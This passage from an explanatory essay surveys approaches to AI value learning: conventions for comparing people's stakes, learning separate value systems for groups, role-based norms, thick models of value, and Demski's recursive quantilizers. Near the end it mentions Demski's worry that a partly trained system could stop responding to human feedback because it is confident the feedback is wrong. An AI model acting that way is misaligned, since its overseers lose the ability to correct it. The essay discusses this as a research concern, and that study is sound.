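| Eventually | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Whichever of Adam and Eve gives way more does the washing up, because they then agree that the other minds it more. Narens and Skyrms prove that their estimates always meet if each new gap between them is smaller than the last and depends continuously on it. They also prove that the couple could end up anywhere between their starting points.

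The result can even depend on whose stakes they put on top of the ratio. If they compare Eve's stakes with Adam's and take the midpoint of their two estimates, they agree on 1.15, so Adam washes up. If they compare Adam's stakes with Eve's, the same opinions become 2.5 and 0.53. The midpoint is then 1.51, so Eve washes up.

Narens and Skyrms reject the idea that comparisons between people have a correct answer in advance. They still make the strong assumption that Adam and Eve each have coherent preferences that the other knows perfectly. If the couple had settled on a ratio of 0.9 between their units, a machine working for them would be wrong to use 1.4. Conventions can also clash when a third person joins. If one unit for Eve counts as two for Adam, and one for Adam counts as two for Susanne, then one for Eve should count as four for Susanne, but Eve and Susanne may have separately agreed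 on three.

But neither test can show that a convention is unfair. Eve may wash up every night because she is more obliging, or because Adam exaggerated at the start. Outsiders have no protection either, so Adam and Eve could agree to leave the dishes for Susanne. The convergence result is a mathematical proof, and nobody has yet collected data from real groups of three to test whether people's comparisons are conventions of this kind.

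### Learning several sets of values

Designers can learn a separate reward function for each person or group instead of a single compromise for everyone. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first use experts' comparisons to learn one reward function for each value, such as efficiency or sustainability. They then use IRL to infer how much weight a particular person gives each value.

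In their example, a short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. If efficiency gets four times the weight, the totals are −9.2 and −9.6, and the driver goes through the city. The algorithm infers the weights from the routes drivers choose.

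*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole societies. People compare pairs of behaviours, both overall and by each value separately. The algorithm then groups people who give the values similar weights, and each group gets its own policy. This would suit raters whose rankings together form a cycle that no single reward model can fit, because each ranking could have its own group.

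The team tested the algorithm on two simulated societies. In one, 15 firefighters had five different ways of weighing professionalism against saving lives no matter what. The algorithm found four or five groups, and firefighters agreed with their group's values on an average of 97 percent of new comparisons. In the other, 28 drivers had 14 different ways of weighing speed of arrival, safety and comfort. The algorithm found only four to six groups, but agreement was still 91 percent. An existing method that doesn't look for groups while learning scored 92 and 89 percent, so the improvement was clear for the firefighters and small for the drivers.

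These methods drop the assumption of one reward function for everyone, but they still treat each person's as fixed. The researchers also still judged error against a true answer, using a "ground truth" they had programmed into simulated people. With real people, they could only check whether a group's reward function predicted its members' comparisons, which would not detect a mistake the members shared.

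Both papers also assume that people largely agree about what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. But among the crowdworkers who asked for truthful AI, some meant cited sources and others meant unpopular opinions. Separate policies don't help when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as a speed limit.

### Rules for a role

For decisions that affect many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning an AI system with standards for its role that everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on. Different systems would have different standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow an agreed ideal of a good assistant.

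Aneri's AI careers adviser shows why this is appealing. Under a sensible standard for careers advisers, it would describe both jobs accurately, warn her that police training might change her values, and leave the decision to her, rather than simply maximise her eventual satisfaction. It could do this without knowing which career she really prefers, or whether there is a fact about that.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish a person's judgement about a norm from what that person wants all things considered. A student may want an AI tutor to give them the answers tonight and still think tutors shouldn't. A reward model trained on the student's choices would mix the two.

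This approach no longer aims to satisfy preferences, so it doesn't require anyone to have a complete or unchanging reward function. The adviser makes a mistake when it breaks the agreed standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for this approach on philosophical grounds and don't test it.

A machine would still have to learn what the norms are. *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda by Abram Demski, describes norms as the result of a complex negotiation between people. People's behaviour contains a lot of information about their norms, but Demski argues that a machine can't learn norms from behaviour alone. If most drivers do 75 where the limit is 70, for example, the norm might be 75, or it might be 70 with most people breaking it. Complaints about speeding would help the machine decide between the two, but it would first have to recognise them as complaints and assume they were sincere.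 Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore applies to norms too.

One advantage of norms over hidden reward functions is that an explicit agreement is public. People can consult the wording, ask those who negotiated it what they meant, and change it if it works badly. The agreement may still favour whoever gave way least, as it did with the dishes.

### Thick models of value

If people agree on standards, someone has to write them down in a form a machine can apply. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that neither preferences nor plain text is adequate for this. Preferences record that someone put their career before their relationships, but not whether they did so out of ambition or under social pressure. Plain text leaves too much open to interpretation. An AI system told to be helpful might respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers,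 refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which.

Their alternative, published in December 2025, is a family of approaches called "thick models of value". These restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. One possible restriction is that a value has to be part of living well, so things people want only as a means to something else don't qualify. When someone says they want money, a system with this restriction would keep asking what the money is for. Under another restriction, a new value counts as an improvement if the person who holds it thinks it corrects an error or omission in the old one. For someone torn between honesty and tact, respect for the person they are talking to might be an improvement on both, because it explains when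 each matters.

Oliver Klingefjord and others developed Moral Graph Elicitation, which puts some of this into practice. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would attend to when choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than asking for their preferences, which might produce a vote for or against abortion, or their principles, which might produce slogans.

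Inverse reinforcement learning treats every choice, apart from slips, as evidence of what someone values. Edelman and colleagues reject this, because a choice can also come from addiction, fashion or pressure. In their approach, a machine is wrong about a value if it fails the restrictions, or if the person wouldn't accept the reasons for moving to it from an earlier one. This standard is more demanding than predicting choices, but some mistakes would still pass. For example, Bob the conspiracy theorist would sincerely say that his new outlook corrects an omission in his old one.

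The restrictions are also normative assumptions, since they would exclude a person's love of money for its own sake. Edelman and colleagues reply that any method of learning preferences already needs a theory of value to decide which questions to ask, so it is better to state the theory openly. That is a good reply, but it doesn't show that their theory is the right one. Their comparison of the alternatives also describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

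The interviews have a further problem, because values can be hard to put into words. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that people often act on values they can't state. The study asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep a diary of responses that didn't fit the situation, and then to work out in a workshop which values were at stake. Participants experienced these responses mainly as unexpected answers or as breakdowns in a task or conversation, and less as ethical violations. The study is small and recruited people through academic contacts, but it suggests a practical standard for identifying errors, in which a user notices that something is wrong and then tries to say what.

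A machine still has to interpret what the user says, and may have influenced it. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said on their own from the model's suggestions that they merely accepted. Their warning applies equally to a language model that interviews people about their values.

### Judges who judge other judges

Demski would also let the machine learn how to interpret feedback. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he assumes that any piece of feedback could be wrong, and that nobody can write a perfect rule for interpreting feedback or for learning such a rule.

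A quantilizer is a deliberately weak optimiser. It ranks a collection of mostly safe options and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. If a random option from the whole collection has probability c of causing a catastrophe, the chosen option has probability at most c/q, because at worst all the catastrophic options are in the top fraction. If c is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1 percent, the risk is at most 1 in 100.

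In Demski's proposal, the options are question-answering systems that can also act as judges, by proposing a collection of safe systems or a way to score systems. People supply the first collection and the first scoring rule, and a quantilizer selects from the collection. In the next round, one selected system supplies the new collection and another, drawn independently, supplies the scoring rule, so no system judges itself. The rounds continue until another round would change nothing.

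The first scoring rule applies human feedback literally. If people mark a behaviour as bad, systems that behave that way drop out in the first round, and people can also mark down judges that tolerate it. Later judges can interpret the feedback less literally and can decide that some of it was mistaken, so the method no longer assumes a fixed behavioural model. An interpretation counts as an error if judges that descend from the original human feedback would reject it.

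Convergence means only that the judges have stopped changing their minds. Demski points out that many other value systems should be just as internally consistent and just as stable. If a bad scoring rule gets through in one round, it can select bad judges for the next, and the procedure does not necessarily correct them.

The safety guarantee also weakens with repetition. Suppose the initial risk is one in a million and each round, by picking from the top tenth, multiplies the bound by ten. After six rounds the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. A commenter on the post suggests requiring each round to halve the risk. If the first round's risk were 0.1 percent, the total could then never exceed 0.2 percent. But the systems from earlier rounds would have to estimate the risk, so the first system would already need to be good at recognising catastrophes.

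Nobody has shown that the procedure improves anyone's values, and it isn't ready to build. The ideal version assumes unlimited computing power. Demski outlines a practical version that alternates between training and new human feedback, but he fears that a partly trained system could stop responding to human feedback on important matters because it had high confidence that the feedback was wrong. He ends the post suspecting that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

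A reviewer who discussed the post with Demski doubted that so many levels of judging were necessary. The reviewer suggested that a language model trained with a crude assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality, might still learn to interpret people's instructions sensibly. Demski replied that the crude assumption would eventually make a powerful system go badly wrong, because it treats the most probable action as the best one even where mistakes are more common than correct choices, as they are for the person outside the doughnut shop.

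The reviewer preferred a system that uses safe default behaviour except in situations on an approved list, which developers would extend as they gained confidence. Such a system would be a collection of narrow learners, and people would have to judge its behaviour in each new situation before adding that situation to the list. Demski expected that developers would eventually want to automate that judgement too.
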